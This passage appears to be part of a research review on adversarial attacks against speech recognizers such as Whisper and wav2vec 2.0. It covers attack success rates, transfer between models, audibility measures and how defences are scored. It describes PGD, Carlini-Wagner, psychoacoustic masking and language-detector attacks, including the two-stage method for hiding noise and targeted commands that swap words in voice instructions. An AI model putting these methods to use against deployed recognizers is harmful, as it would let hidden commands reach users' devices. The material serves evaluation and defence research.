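Whisper large had a WER of 32.6% under white noise as strong as the speech, and 34.1% under PGD noise with a hundredth of that amplitude. Whisper small is similar to the SpeechBrain model in size and in accuracy on clean speech. White noise damaged its accuracy far less, but PGD did almost the same damage to both models. Whisper's huge training set therefore helps against random noise but gives no visible protection against untargeted attacks.

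The two kinds of noise differ so much in effect because a recording has so many samples. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient. PGD lines δ up with g, so the change is ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. Random noise has no preferred direction, so in a recording of N samples its typical effect on the loss is smaller by a factor of √N, and it lowers the loss about as often as it raises it. For the 10-second example recording, √N is 400, or 52 dB. This calculation holds only for quiet noise, since white noise at 0 dB causes errors mainly by drowning out the speech.

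The Whisper study has no white-noise result at 35 or 40 dB to compare with PGD, but two papers from 2026 use matched controls. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* tests uniform random noise under the same per-sample limits as PGD, on Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 base. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* compares PGD with Gaussian noise, babble and a competing speaker at SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, on wav2vec 2.0 and the similar model WavLM. The second paper estimates each layer's local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the layer's vectors vary around a given point. At low SNRs, every kind of noise raised this number. At high SNRs, it returned towards normal under ordinary noise but stayed high in the early layers under PGD.

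The Whisper results also include clear cases where PGD missed damaging noise. On medium.en, the Carlini-Wagner attack forced its sentence on 76.5% of the recordings at a mean SNR of 40.5 dB. A forced sentence gets nearly every true word wrong, so noise this quiet can evidently raise the WER to roughly 75% or more. PGD raised it to only 39.3% at 40 dB, and to 52.9% at 35 dB, where its noise had nearly twice the amplitude. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran on 17 recordings and PGD on 75, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Carlini-Wagner attack also ran for ten times as many iterations, and PGD's loss favours making a few words very improbable over getting every word wrong. PGD also fell short on small.en and on the SpeechBrain model.

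These results do not clearly show whether larger models are really more robust. PGD caused fewer errors as Whisper's size increased, but larger models are also deeper, which may make their gradients harder to follow. The targeted attack gives some independent evidence that size helps, because it needed much louder noise on the multilingual medium and large models than on tiny. However, medium.en is as big as medium, and the attack succeeded on it with less than a third of the noise amplitude needed on medium.

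Olivier and Raj take such differences as a sign that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. The PGD results show no such benefit, since PGD did more damage to small than to small.en and about the same to medium and medium.en. The targeted attack was tested on only 17 recordings per model, and it succeeded on nine for small and 14 for small.en.

The paper's inconsistent SNRs affect two parts of the table. The success rates for the medium and large models evidently include attacks below the paper's minimum of 30 dB. The paper's text also gives 30 dB for the column labelled 35 dB. The label is probably correct, because a later experiment with a smoothing defence repeats the undefended base model's WER of 90.3% and again gives the SNR as 35 dB.

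### Attacking the language detector

Multilingual Whisper models can also be attacked through language detection. The decoder begins with special tokens that specify the language and the task. If the user has not set the language, Whisper first predicts it from the audio. An attacker can use targeted PGD to make Whisper predict a wrong language, which then degrades the transcript.

Making Whisper detect a false language is much easier than making it transcribe a chosen sentence, because only one choice has to change. Olivier and Raj used just 30 steps and an SNR of 45 dB, at which the noise has less than 1/170 of the amplitude of the speech. They attacked Whisper medium with 100 recordings in each of seven languages, and tried English, Tagalog and Serbian as the false language.

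The attack did the most damage in languages with little training data. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and the attack could raise it to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For well-represented languages such as English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. In the languages rarest in the training data, the transcripts of attacked audio were mostly nonsense that mixed the true language with the false one.

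*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) confirms that the detected language has this much influence. When the researchers edited the part of the encoder's output that represents language, Whisper detected a different language and transcribed the speech in it. Whisper also makes this kind of error without any attack on recordings that switch between two languages, where it loses or translates the words in the language it did not detect.

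Olivier and Raj also made a universal version, a single 30-second perturbation that works on many recordings. They trained it on 70 sentences, ten from each of seven languages, with 2,000 passes through the set and Serbian as the target. At an SNR of about 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages on recordings not used in training. Noise computed for each recording can raise the WER more, but with the universal version the attacker needs no further computation and could add the noise to live speech.

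The 0.64-second snippet that silences Whisper is also universal. According to *Muting Whisper* (2024), it works across different kinds of recordings and can carry over to other speech tasks, but it affects only Whisper models. A user can block the language attack by setting the language in advance, because Whisper then skips language detection. This does not stop attacks on the transcript itself.

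### Noise computed on one model and used on another

Everything so far assumes the attacker has the weights of the recognizer under attack. Without them, an attacker can compute noise on a public model, called a proxy, and hope it transfers. Olivier and Raj tested this on selected pairs of models in their seven-model comparison. In the table, the noise transferred if the WER is high for PGD or the target WER is low for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

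| Proxy | Model under attack | WER, PGD at 25 dB | Target WER, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84.4% | 61.1% |
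| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37.5% | 62.7% |

PGD noise did limited damage when transferred between unrelated models, and targeted noise almost never worked. Sharing an encoder was enough for PGD noise to transfer between the two LSTM models, but not for targeted noise to produce the chosen sentence. Noise transferred much more easily between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models, which started from the same pretrained weights. Targeted noise reproduced about half of the target's words in one direction and nearly 40% in the other. Targeted noise from the large model also partly worked on a base model with different initial weights.

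Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then designed an attack for transfer. To keep the noise from exploiting the peculiarities of one model, the attack sums the losses of two proxies, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large, and switches off random parts of them during the search. It runs for 10,000 steps under a fixed per-sample limit and uses a third model, Data2Vec base, to choose which perturbation to keep.

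They tested the resulting 85 recordings on 12 other recognizers. They scored each recognizer as one minus the target WER, which gives credit for partial matches, whereas the success rates above count only exact sentences. The six recognizers with self-supervised pretraining on the same audiobook collections as the proxies scored between 50% and 81%. Two pretrained on different data scored about 20%, and the four without self-supervised pretraining scored 6% to 8%.

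To rule out accuracy or architecture as the explanation, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch and compared them with pretrained networks of the same design. Some of the pretrained networks were fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, which made them no more accurate than those trained from scratch. Noise from the well-trained pretrained proxies still made other pretrained models output 25% to 47% of the target's characters. Between pretrained models and those trained from scratch, the figure was at most about 11%, below the 15% to 20% that two random sentences have in common.

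Olivier and colleagues attribute this to the features the models learn. A targeted perturbation has to set many features of the sound to particular values, so it transfers only if the other model has similar features. Self-supervised training seems to lead different models to learn similar features. This would also explain why transfer weakens when the pretraining data differ.

The strength of the noise is less certain than these comparisons. The paper states that a limit of 0.015 on each sample gives an average SNR of 30 dB. On the 10-second example recording, that limit guarantees only 12 dB, so the noise would have to average about an eighth of the limit to reach 30 dB. This is possible because the attack penalises loud noise. But the same noise raised the WER to between 63% and 91% on the four models without self-supervised pretraining, far more than PGD noise at 25 dB did when transferred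 between unrelated models. The noise may have been louder than stated, although the two extra proxies and the longer search could also explain the difference.

Transfer to Whisper looks much harder, since in *Hearing the Unspoken* noise computed on CTC models hardly affected Whisper small. Transfer is a more serious threat when a private model is fine-tuned from a public one, because the two share most of their weights. Nafez and colleagues study that case.

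### Speech Robust Bench and newer recognizers

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tests recognizers against PGD as well as accents, echo, background noise and sound effects. The PGD attack uses L2 budgets of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, and the score is the average increase in WER over the four. The models include Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. The next table gives the increases in percentage points on audiobooks (LibriSpeech) and TED talks (TEDLIUM).

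| Model | LibriSpeech | TEDLIUM | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT extra-large | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| DeepSpeech | 62.9 | 51.5 | not listed |
| Canary 1B | 61.7 | none | 61.7 |

Shah and colleagues conclude from the averages that wav2vec 2.0 models resist attacks best and that CTC models are more robust than encoder-decoder models. Both conclusions depend on the TED talk results. On audiobooks, Whisper large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 large are practically equal, and HuBERT is worse than either. DeepSpeech is also a CTC model but has no comparable advantage on TED talks, so CTC alone can't explain that advantage. Canary's average covers only audiobooks, so it isn't comparable with the others.

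The benchmark's attack also seems to have been rather weak. On Whisper small, it raised the WER on LibriSpeech by 71.1 points, averaged over SNRs from 40 down to 10 dB. In the earlier Whisper study, PGD added 73.4 points at 35 dB, and an average that includes the louder noise at 20 and 10 dB should be much higher. A less thorough search would explain the low figure, so the benchmark probably overstates how robust its models are, possibly more for some models than for others.

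Other results in the benchmark are less sensitive to this problem. Parakeet and Canary are among the best models on clean speech and ordinary noise, but PGD added 62 to 71 points to their WERs. One version of Parakeet is a transducer, a design common in live transcription that works through the audio frame by frame, as CTC does, but also uses its earlier output. Olivier and Raj had noted that their 2022 comparison left out transducers. PGD added 69.1 points to the transducer's WER and 71.2 to that of a CTC version of the same size, so the design made little difference. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) uses the Carlini-Wagner attack as a baseline on another Nvidia transducer.

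PGD raised WER more in Spanish than in English. On audiobooks, it added 65.0 points to Whisper large-v2's WER in Spanish and 43.6 in English. For Canary, it added 84.3 points in Spanish and 61.7 in English. On LibriSpeech, attacked Whisper models made significantly more errors on women's speech than on men's, which surprised Shah and colleagues because the attack is not designed around any particular pitch range.

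They also tested universal noise designed to alter the transcript directly. On LibriSpeech, it added 29.0 points to wav2vec 2.0 large's WER but only 1.7 to Whisper medium's. The universal language attack added at least 20 points to Whisper medium's WER. The two attacks used different recordings and training methods, but the language detector seems easier to attack with universal noise than the transcript is.

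In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) attacked a more recent Whisper model, distil-Whisper, which is a compressed version of large-v3. At 35 dB, the WER rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, which doesn't support the abstract's claim of effective attacks at 35 dB within a minute. The WER reached 38% only at 11 dB. They used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and applied it to the acoustic features rather than the waveform. On Whisper tiny, FGSM raised the WER from 5.60% to 5.66% at 35 dB, whereas PGD in the earlier study had reached 103% at the same ratio. We can therefore infer little from these figures about distil-Whisper's robustness to PGD.

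Even the 11 dB figure is doubtful. In one table, a step size of 0.06 gives DeepSpeech a character error rate of 51.35% at an SNR of 22 dB, but a second table lists the same step size and error rate at 6 dB. The 6 dB figure is consistent with the starting value of about 42 dB at a step size of 0.001, because making the step 60 times as large lowers the SNR by 35.6 dB. The same calculation puts distil-Whisper's 38% at about −1 dB, where the noise is slightly stronger than the speech.

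The study used PGD for its targeted attacks, with 350 steps, but reports only five examples and no success rate. Changing a word or two required noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 to 31 dB. For example, "Okay Google, open Youtube" became "Okay Google, uninstall Youtube" at 22 dB. Replacing a whole sentence required louder noise, at 15 and 18 dB. The 2026 tests of 12 recognizers by Pizarro and colleagues are more informative about success rates on recent models.

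## What a signal-to-noise figure says about audibility

Noise at 35 dB has less than one fiftieth of the amplitude of the speech, but that does not determine whether a person would hear it. Researchers often use a threshold to judge audibility. In 2021 *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* put the threshold at 20 to 25 dB, above which a person would typically find the noise hard to perceive. A year later Olivier and Raj, who also wrote the 2021 paper, used a stricter standard. They called 20 dB "acceptable", meaning that the noise does not disturb comprehension, and estimated that noise becomes imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. In 2026 Nafez and colleagues chose 27 dB to keep their noise "nearly imperceptible".

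These thresholds are far apart, since noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB has ten times the amplitude of noise at 40 dB. All are rules of thumb, not results of listening tests. Olivier and Raj describe their 2022 figures as approximate because measures such as the L2 norm do not closely match human perception. Nafez and colleagues support theirs with quality scores computed by software.

### Why noise at the same SNR can sound different

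SNR depends on every difference between two waveforms, audible or not. Lowering a recording's amplitude by 10% creates a perturbation of −0.1 times the recording and an SNR of 20 dB, although the volume drops by only 0.9 dB and there is no hiss. Flipping the sign of every sample gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet the recording sounds the same.

The pitch and timing of adversarial noise affect how easily people hear it. Human hearing is most sensitive at a few thousand hertz. In a quiet room, a 100 Hz hum has to be more than 20 dB stronger than a 3,000 Hz tone before most people notice it.

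Loud sounds also hide fainter ones at nearby frequencies, which is called masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which raises the hearing threshold for the frequencies around it. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that comes shortly after it or, for a much briefer moment, before it.

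Suppose the speech in a short stretch of a recording has a total level of 60 dB. Near a loud vowel's main frequency, the speech masks any noise below 45 dB, while in a quieter band it masks only noise below 20 dB. The table compares two perturbations.

| | Noise near the vowel's frequency | Noise in the quieter band | Total noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking threshold | 45 dB | 20 dB | | |
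| Perturbation A | 30 dB | 30 dB | 33 dB | 27 dB |
| Perturbation B | 43 dB | 15 dB | 43 dB | 17 dB |

Perturbation A exceeds the threshold in the quieter band by 10 dB, so a listener may hear it. Perturbation B stays below both thresholds and should be inaudible, even though its SNR is 10 dB lower.

Pauses contain no speech to mask added noise. In the half-silent recording used earlier to explain segmental SNR, steady noise at an overall SNR of 27 dB would have about 4.5 times the amplitude of the background noise in the pause.

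### The psychoacoustic attack

An attacker can exploit masking by putting the noise where the speech hides it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) based a targeted attack on this idea in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They first computed a masking threshold for every frequency in every short window of the original recording. Each window is 2,048 samples long, or 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second, and a new one starts every 512 samples.

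In each window, the program looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear and stronger than anything else close to them in pitch. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency, by less the further away the other frequency is. The program combines these effects with the hearing threshold in quiet. The attack then penalises only the noise that rises above the combined threshold:

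masking penalty = average over all frequencies of max(noise level − masking threshold, 0)

with both levels in decibels. For the two bands in the table, the penalty is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 for perturbation A and zero for perturbation B. A penalty on the L2 norm would prefer A.

The attack runs in two stages.

1. Find a perturbation that produces the target sentence, using gradient-sign steps under a cap that falls as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.
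2. Remove the cap and continue from this perturbation, now minimising the loss on the target plus α times the masking penalty. The weight α starts at a small value such as 0.05. Every 20 iterations, raise it if the recognizer outputs the target. Every 50 iterations, lower it if the recognizer does not.

Qin and colleagues split the attack into two stages because they found it difficult to minimise the masking penalty from the start. It is hard to push very loud noise below the masking threshold while also fooling the recognizer, but noise that is already fairly quiet needs only modest rearrangement. Their first stage limits the noise only through the cap. Olivier and Raj's first stage is the full Carlini-Wagner attack with its penalty on ‖δ‖₂², and their second stage replaces that penalty with the masking penalty.

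The second stage is unlikely to improve the SNR much, because once the noise at some frequency is below the threshold, making it quieter doesn't lower the penalty. The attack can even add noise there if that helps to keep the target sentence, so the second stage redistributes the noise more than it reduces it. Olivier and Raj found that the psychoacoustic attack's SNRs were within 3 dB of the Carlini-Wagner attack's on the seven recognizers they compared. They left the psychoacoustic attack out of their results table because its figures were nearly identical, so the table doesn't show what the second stage achieves.

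Other attacks that use masking have also raised the SNR, but became less reliable. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) merged the two stages into one and used a more detailed hearing model, which treats tones and noise-like sounds as different kinds of maskers. Their attack had a better SNR and better listener judgments than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but a higher word error rate. In *IMPERIO*, the study of attacks through loudspeakers, Schönherr and colleagues found that hearing thresholds raised the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 11.5 dB in one setting, while the number of successful recordings fell from five out of 20 to none. They also note that segmental SNR counts all the added noise, so it overstates how much noise a listener hears when much of it is masked.

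A masking threshold is an estimate. The playback volume is unknown, so Qin and colleagues assume that the loudest component in each window reaches 96 dB, which is very loud for speech. At a normal volume, more of the faint noise would fall below the limit of hearing, so this assumption tends to overstate how audible the noise is. The long windows may cause the opposite error. If a word begins abruptly near the end of a window, the calculation may count noise from a tenth of a second earlier as masked, even though a listener could hear it.

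### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 audiobook recordings on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer from Google, and produced the exact target sentence every time. They then played 100 of the attacked recordings, along with Carlini-Wagner versions with the same targets, to 80 listeners recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The listeners were asked to wear headphones, and each answered 20 questions in one of three experiments. The researchers excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

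| Experiment | For comparison | Carlini-Wagner | Psychoacoustic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single recording | 19% for unaltered originals | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as the more natural of two | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the recording identical to the original | 85% when both were the original | 24% | 76% |

Masking clearly made the noise harder to hear. When listeners heard one recording at a time, they reported noise in the masked versions about as often as in the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, they still picked out the original two thirds of the time, so the noise was not completely inaudible.

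The answers also depended on what else the listeners heard. In a second study, Qin and colleagues used louder perturbations designed to survive simulated room echo. Listeners reported noise in all of these recordings before the masking stage and in 83% after it. They reported noise in 6% of the unaltered recordings, down from 19% in the first study. The researchers suggest that obvious noise in some recordings made the clean ones easier to recognise. A figure such as 23% therefore means little without the figure for clean speech from the same experiment.

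The 2018 study by Schönherr and colleagues controlled the listening conditions better and also reported SNRs. Their attack on Kaldi, a widely used recognition toolkit, limits the noise to hearing thresholds plus a tolerance of λ decibels, so a higher λ loosens the limit. The average SNR was 15.9 dB without thresholds, 17.9 dB at λ = 40, 21.8 dB at λ = 20 and 19.4 dB at λ = 0.

In the first test, 22 people listened through headphones in a soundproofed room and typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the attacked ones. None understood the hidden command, even when they heard the perturbation alone. This fits the claim that noise at about 20 dB does not disturb comprehension.

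The second test used MUSHRA, a standard method in which people rate several versions of the same recording from 0 to 100, with an unlabelled copy of the original among them. The researchers excluded three of the 30 participants for unreliable ratings. The others rated nine sets of speech, music and birdsong. They rated the versions made without hearing thresholds lowest, significantly below those made with them. They usually rated the original above all the attacked versions, although in one birdsong set the difference was barely noticeable. Listeners who can compare recordings directly can therefore hear noise at around 20 dB, despite the 2021 rule of thumb.

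The ratings did not follow the SNRs exactly. Listeners gave λ = 0 a slightly higher average rating than λ = 20, although the SNR for λ = 0 was 2.4 dB lower. The evidence is weak, because the difference in ratings was not significant and the SNRs do not describe the nine rated sets alone.

Some other tests mainly measured whether people could still understand the speech or recognise the hidden command. For *SirenAttack*, participants on Mechanical Turk identified 92.0% of attacked single-word recordings correctly, compared with 93.5% of the originals. But 38.5% of participants found the attacked recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy, so the paper's claim that the attack is stealthy is hard to accept.

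*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes online surveys on six recordings, in which 25 participants per recording chose the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the about three expected from guessing. The phrase was evidently well hidden, but the paper also concludes that the perturbations sound like mere noise, which people can notice without understanding it.

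*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) also points out that researchers who run online tests on Mechanical Turk have little control over people's hearing or equipment. Someone with cheap earphones on a noisy street may miss a hiss that is obvious in a quiet room. The paper recommends a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones for any claim that noise is imperceptible, and uses its own online test only to check whether attacked recordings sound plausible. The study by Ettenhofer and colleagues has the same limitation, since its 25 listeners were colleagues and friends who could take part on their phones.

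Experimenters can use SNR during development and check audibility with human listeners at the end. *Dompteur* (2021) tests a defence meant to force attackers to use audible noise. It uses segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality, then reports a MUSHRA test confirming that listeners could hear the perturbations.

### PESQ and other computed scores

Listening tests take time, so many researchers use software that predicts their results. One common tool, PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), uses a model of hearing to compare an altered recording with the original. It gives a score from about −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better.

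PESQ and SNR can give conflicting results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a student research poster by Parveez, reports both for three attacks on 113 audiobook recordings. One of the attacks, AdvReverb, makes its perturbation resemble the echo of a room.

| Recognizer | Attack | Mean SNR | Mean PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | AdvReverb | 15.5 dB | 1.86 |
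| wav2vec 2.0 | Carlini-Wagner | 18.9 dB | 1.64 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 24.2 dB | 2.07 |
| Whisper base.en | AdvReverb | 18.7 dB | 2.13 |
| Whisper base.en | Carlini-Wagner | 23.8 dB | 2.16 |
| Whisper base.en | PGD | 24.7 dB | 2.11 |

On wav2vec 2.0, the Carlini-Wagner attack has a higher SNR than AdvReverb but a lower PESQ score. On Whisper, AdvReverb and PGD have almost the same PESQ score, although their SNRs differ by 6 dB. A likely reason is that an echo follows the speech and fades in the pauses, so the speech masks it better than it would a steady hiss. The poster includes no listening tests, so it can't show which measure is closer to what people hear.

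The poster also gives reason to doubt the 38 dB average that Olivier and Raj reported for PGD on Whisper with a limit of 0.005 on each sample. Parveez measured only about 24 to 25 dB for PGD perturbations with an average peak of 0.005. By Olivier and Raj's rule of thumb, noise would be imperceptible at 38 dB but only acceptable at 25 dB.

Nafez and colleagues provide the most detailed computed analysis, in an appendix on about four hours of attacked Polish speech. At their minimum SNR of 27 dB, the perturbation has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. They report three scores:

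- **STOI**, which predicts intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97. Listeners should therefore understand practically every word.
- **The coefficient of variation** of the energy from frame to frame was 0.05. This is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the noise was almost perfectly steady.
- **PESQ** was 3.0, which they describe as fair to good.

They attribute the loss in PESQ mainly to noise in the silent intervals between words, where they say listeners may faintly hear it. "Nearly imperceptible" is therefore a generous description. They present the noise's steadiness as an advantage, since a constant hiss is less jarring than sudden bursts, but steady noise also stays equally loud when the speech stops.

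Their PESQ score is much higher than the 2.1 that Parveez measured for PGD on Whisper, although the SNRs may differ by only 2 or 3 dB. The recordings were different, and perhaps the version of PESQ was too, so computed quality scores are no easier to compare across papers than SNRs. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* suggests that better predictions will need more data from listeners. At least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and attacked music clips for this 2025 study. The researchers compared existing measures with these ratings and concluded that the field needs a model closer to human perception.

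### Why researchers keep using SNR

Despite these problems, SNR is a practical way to limit an attack's perturbation. It takes one line of code to compute, and PGD can bring a perturbation back within the corresponding L2 budget with one multiplication. A masking penalty is also differentiable, but Qin and colleagues needed a second stage of optimisation to use it.

SNR also depends on fewer choices than a masking threshold does. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same waveforms will get the same SNR, but masking thresholds for the same recording may differ because of the window length, the assumed playback volume or the treatment of noise-like maskers. A result such as "no noise above the threshold" is therefore specific to the hearing model used.

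An L2 budget can also come with a mathematical guarantee. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* proves one for a recognizer that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its input. Suppose that, with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, its transcript stays within a chosen word error rate of some sentence. The transcript will then stay within that error rate more than half of the time for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

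R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every perturbation of that size, however an attacker computes it. The size is very small, however. With σ = 0.02 and p = 99%, R is 0.047, which is an SNR of 54 dB for the 10-second example recording. Attacks at 30 or 40 dB are far outside this range.

SNR is most informative when the perturbations are of the same kind. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker identification systems, notes that SNR and the usual norms cannot directly reflect human perception. In its listening test, however, speech with added noise sounded steadily better as the SNR increased. It is therefore reasonable to compare PGD on two recognizers at 30 dB, since both attackers have the same budget and produce similar noise, but not to compare the audibility of PGD and AdvReverb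 by their SNRs.

Researchers can also limit both the SNR and the audible noise. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) studies attacks on programs that clean up noisy speech. It combines a masking threshold with an L2 budget and varies the threshold's tolerance from 0 to 40 dB. The budget makes attacks comparable, and the threshold keeps the noise where people are less likely to hear it.

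A researcher who claims that nobody would notice an attack still needs to test it on listeners, and the right test depends on how people would hear the recording. Someone who plays an uploaded video hears only the altered version, as in the first experiment by Qin and colleagues. A moderator who has the original can compare the two, as in the other experiments, and is much more likely to notice a difference.

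## How defences are scored against each attack

A defence may process the audio before recognition or train the recognizer further. An experimenter tests the defence by attacking the defended recognizer and scoring its transcripts. The choice of score matters because a defence can keep the attacker's sentence out of the transcript and still leave the transcript unusable.

### What each measure shows

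Żelasko and colleagues measure word error rate in the three ways listed in the first three rows of the table. The other two measures in the table are common in tests of targeted attacks.

| Measure | Recording | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean WER | Not attacked, defence switched on | What the defence costs in normal use |
| Ground-truth WER | Attacked, compared with what the speaker said | Denial of service |
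| Target WER | Attacked, compared with the attacker's sentence | How close the attacker came to controlling the transcript |
| Exact-match success | Attacked, compared with the attacker's sentence | How often the attacker controlled it completely |
| SNR needed | Attacked until the target appears | How loud the noise had to be |

Suppose someone says "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow" and the attacker wants the recognizer to output "transfer all money to this account". Each row of the next table is a transcript the recognizer might output under attack.

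| Transcript | Ground-truth WER | Target WER | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer all money to this account | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| transfer all money to the account | 100% | 17% | No |
| them eating stars and line two more | 117% | 117% | No |
| the meeting starts at night tomorrow | 17% | 100% | No |

In the last two rows the attacker fails to get the target sentence, but only the last transcript is useful to the speaker. The gibberish still scores higher as a defence on target WER, at 117% against 100%. Under exact match, the second row counts as a failed attack, although a person or program acting on that transcript would probably do what the attacker wanted.

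Żelasko and colleagues found real cases of this kind when they ran the psychoacoustic attack on DeepSpeech 2. Adding random noise to the input raised the target WER from 5.1% to 80.1%, but the ground-truth WER stayed at 98.8%. A vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from its spectrogram, raised the target WER to 101.8% and lowered the ground-truth WER to 48.0%. The attacker's sentence was gone, but the transcripts still had about one error for every two spoken words.

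Every score under attack should be reported with the clean WER. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine audio with other inputs, gives both the WER under attack and its rise over the clean WER. The rise alone can make a bad defence look good. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, PGD at 35 dB raised the WER of an undefended DeepSpeech 2 from 8% to 63%, a rise of 55 points. With strong random noise added to the input and no other change, the attack raised the WER by only 7 points, but the WER without the attack was already 72%.

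The relative weight of the error rates on clean and attacked speech depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose defence A has a WER of 5% on clean speech and 40% under attack, and defence B has 15% and 35%. If a share q of all recordings is attacked, the average WER is (5 + 35q)% for A and (15 + 20q)% for B. B has the lower average only if more than two thirds of recordings are attacked, which is unlikely for most services.

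### A curve for PGD, a noise level for Carlini-Wagner

PGD causes errors at a set perturbation size, so defences against it are naturally scored by ground-truth WER at a fixed SNR. One SNR is not enough to rank defences. The table gives WERs from the 2021 smoothing paper for two defences that add the same amount of random noise and then vote over 16 transcripts. One uses a DeepSpeech 2 model fine-tuned on noisy speech, while the other does not change the model and filters the noise out before recognition.

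| Defence | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on noise | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Noise filter | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 83% |

The fine-tuned model outperforms the filter at 35 dB but does worse at 20 dB. The SNR labels are uncertain because the paper misprints its formula for the perturbation limit, but both defences were tested against the same attack, so the change in ranking doesn't depend on the labels being correct.

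The curve also shows how much more noise an attacker needs against a defended model. The undefended model had a WER of 63% at 35 dB, and the fine-tuned model reached a similar 60% only at 25 dB, so causing that much damage took about 10 dB more noise.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, by contrast, has no fixed noise budget and nearly always makes the recognizer output most of the target sentence eventually. In the smoothing paper, the ground-truth WER under this attack was 100% for every version of the recognizer, defended or not, and the target WER never exceeded 13%. Both figures serve mainly as a check that the attack ran properly. The defences differ in SNR, which was 27 dB for the undefended model and 8 dB for the fine-tuned defence in the table, meaning the attacker needed about nine times the noise amplitude to beat the defence. The same defence therefore gave an advantage of 19 dB against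 this attack and about 10 dB against PGD.

Unequal success rates complicate this comparison. The target WER was 0% without the defence and 6% with it, so some attacks on the defended model missed part of the target sentence even at 8 dB. Failures also distort the mean SNR, as explained earlier. The median avoids this if failures rank below every success. In the earlier example, with successes at 40, 38, 35, 28 and 12 dB, the median stays at 35 dB even if the last two attacks fail. An experimenter can also plot a curve for the targeted attack, showing the share of recordings on which the exact target appeared at or above each SNR.

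The appropriate score for a defence depends on whether the attack has a fixed perturbation budget, regardless of the attack's name. Nafez and colleagues made the Carlini-Wagner attack untargeted and projected its perturbations to keep the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 27 dB, the same limit they used for PGD. The signal-to-noise ratio then no longer distinguishes the attacks, so the defence is scored by word error rate (WER).

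### Comparing two defences fairly

A fair comparison changes only the defence. The following procedure covers both attacks.

1. Use the same recordings, the same underlying recognizer and the same decoding for both defences. Standardise spelling and punctuation in the same way before scoring.
2. Measure the clean WER of the undefended recognizer and of each defended version.
3. Run PGD with the same norm, SNRs, number of steps, step size and restarts. Add random noise of the same strength as a control. Report the ground-truth WER at each SNR.
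4. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack with the same target for each recording, the same iterations and the same schedule for lowering the cap. Report exact-match success together with the SNR needed.
5. Repeat both attacks in a form adapted to each defence. For each recording, keep the more damaging result.
6. Give an interval for every score.

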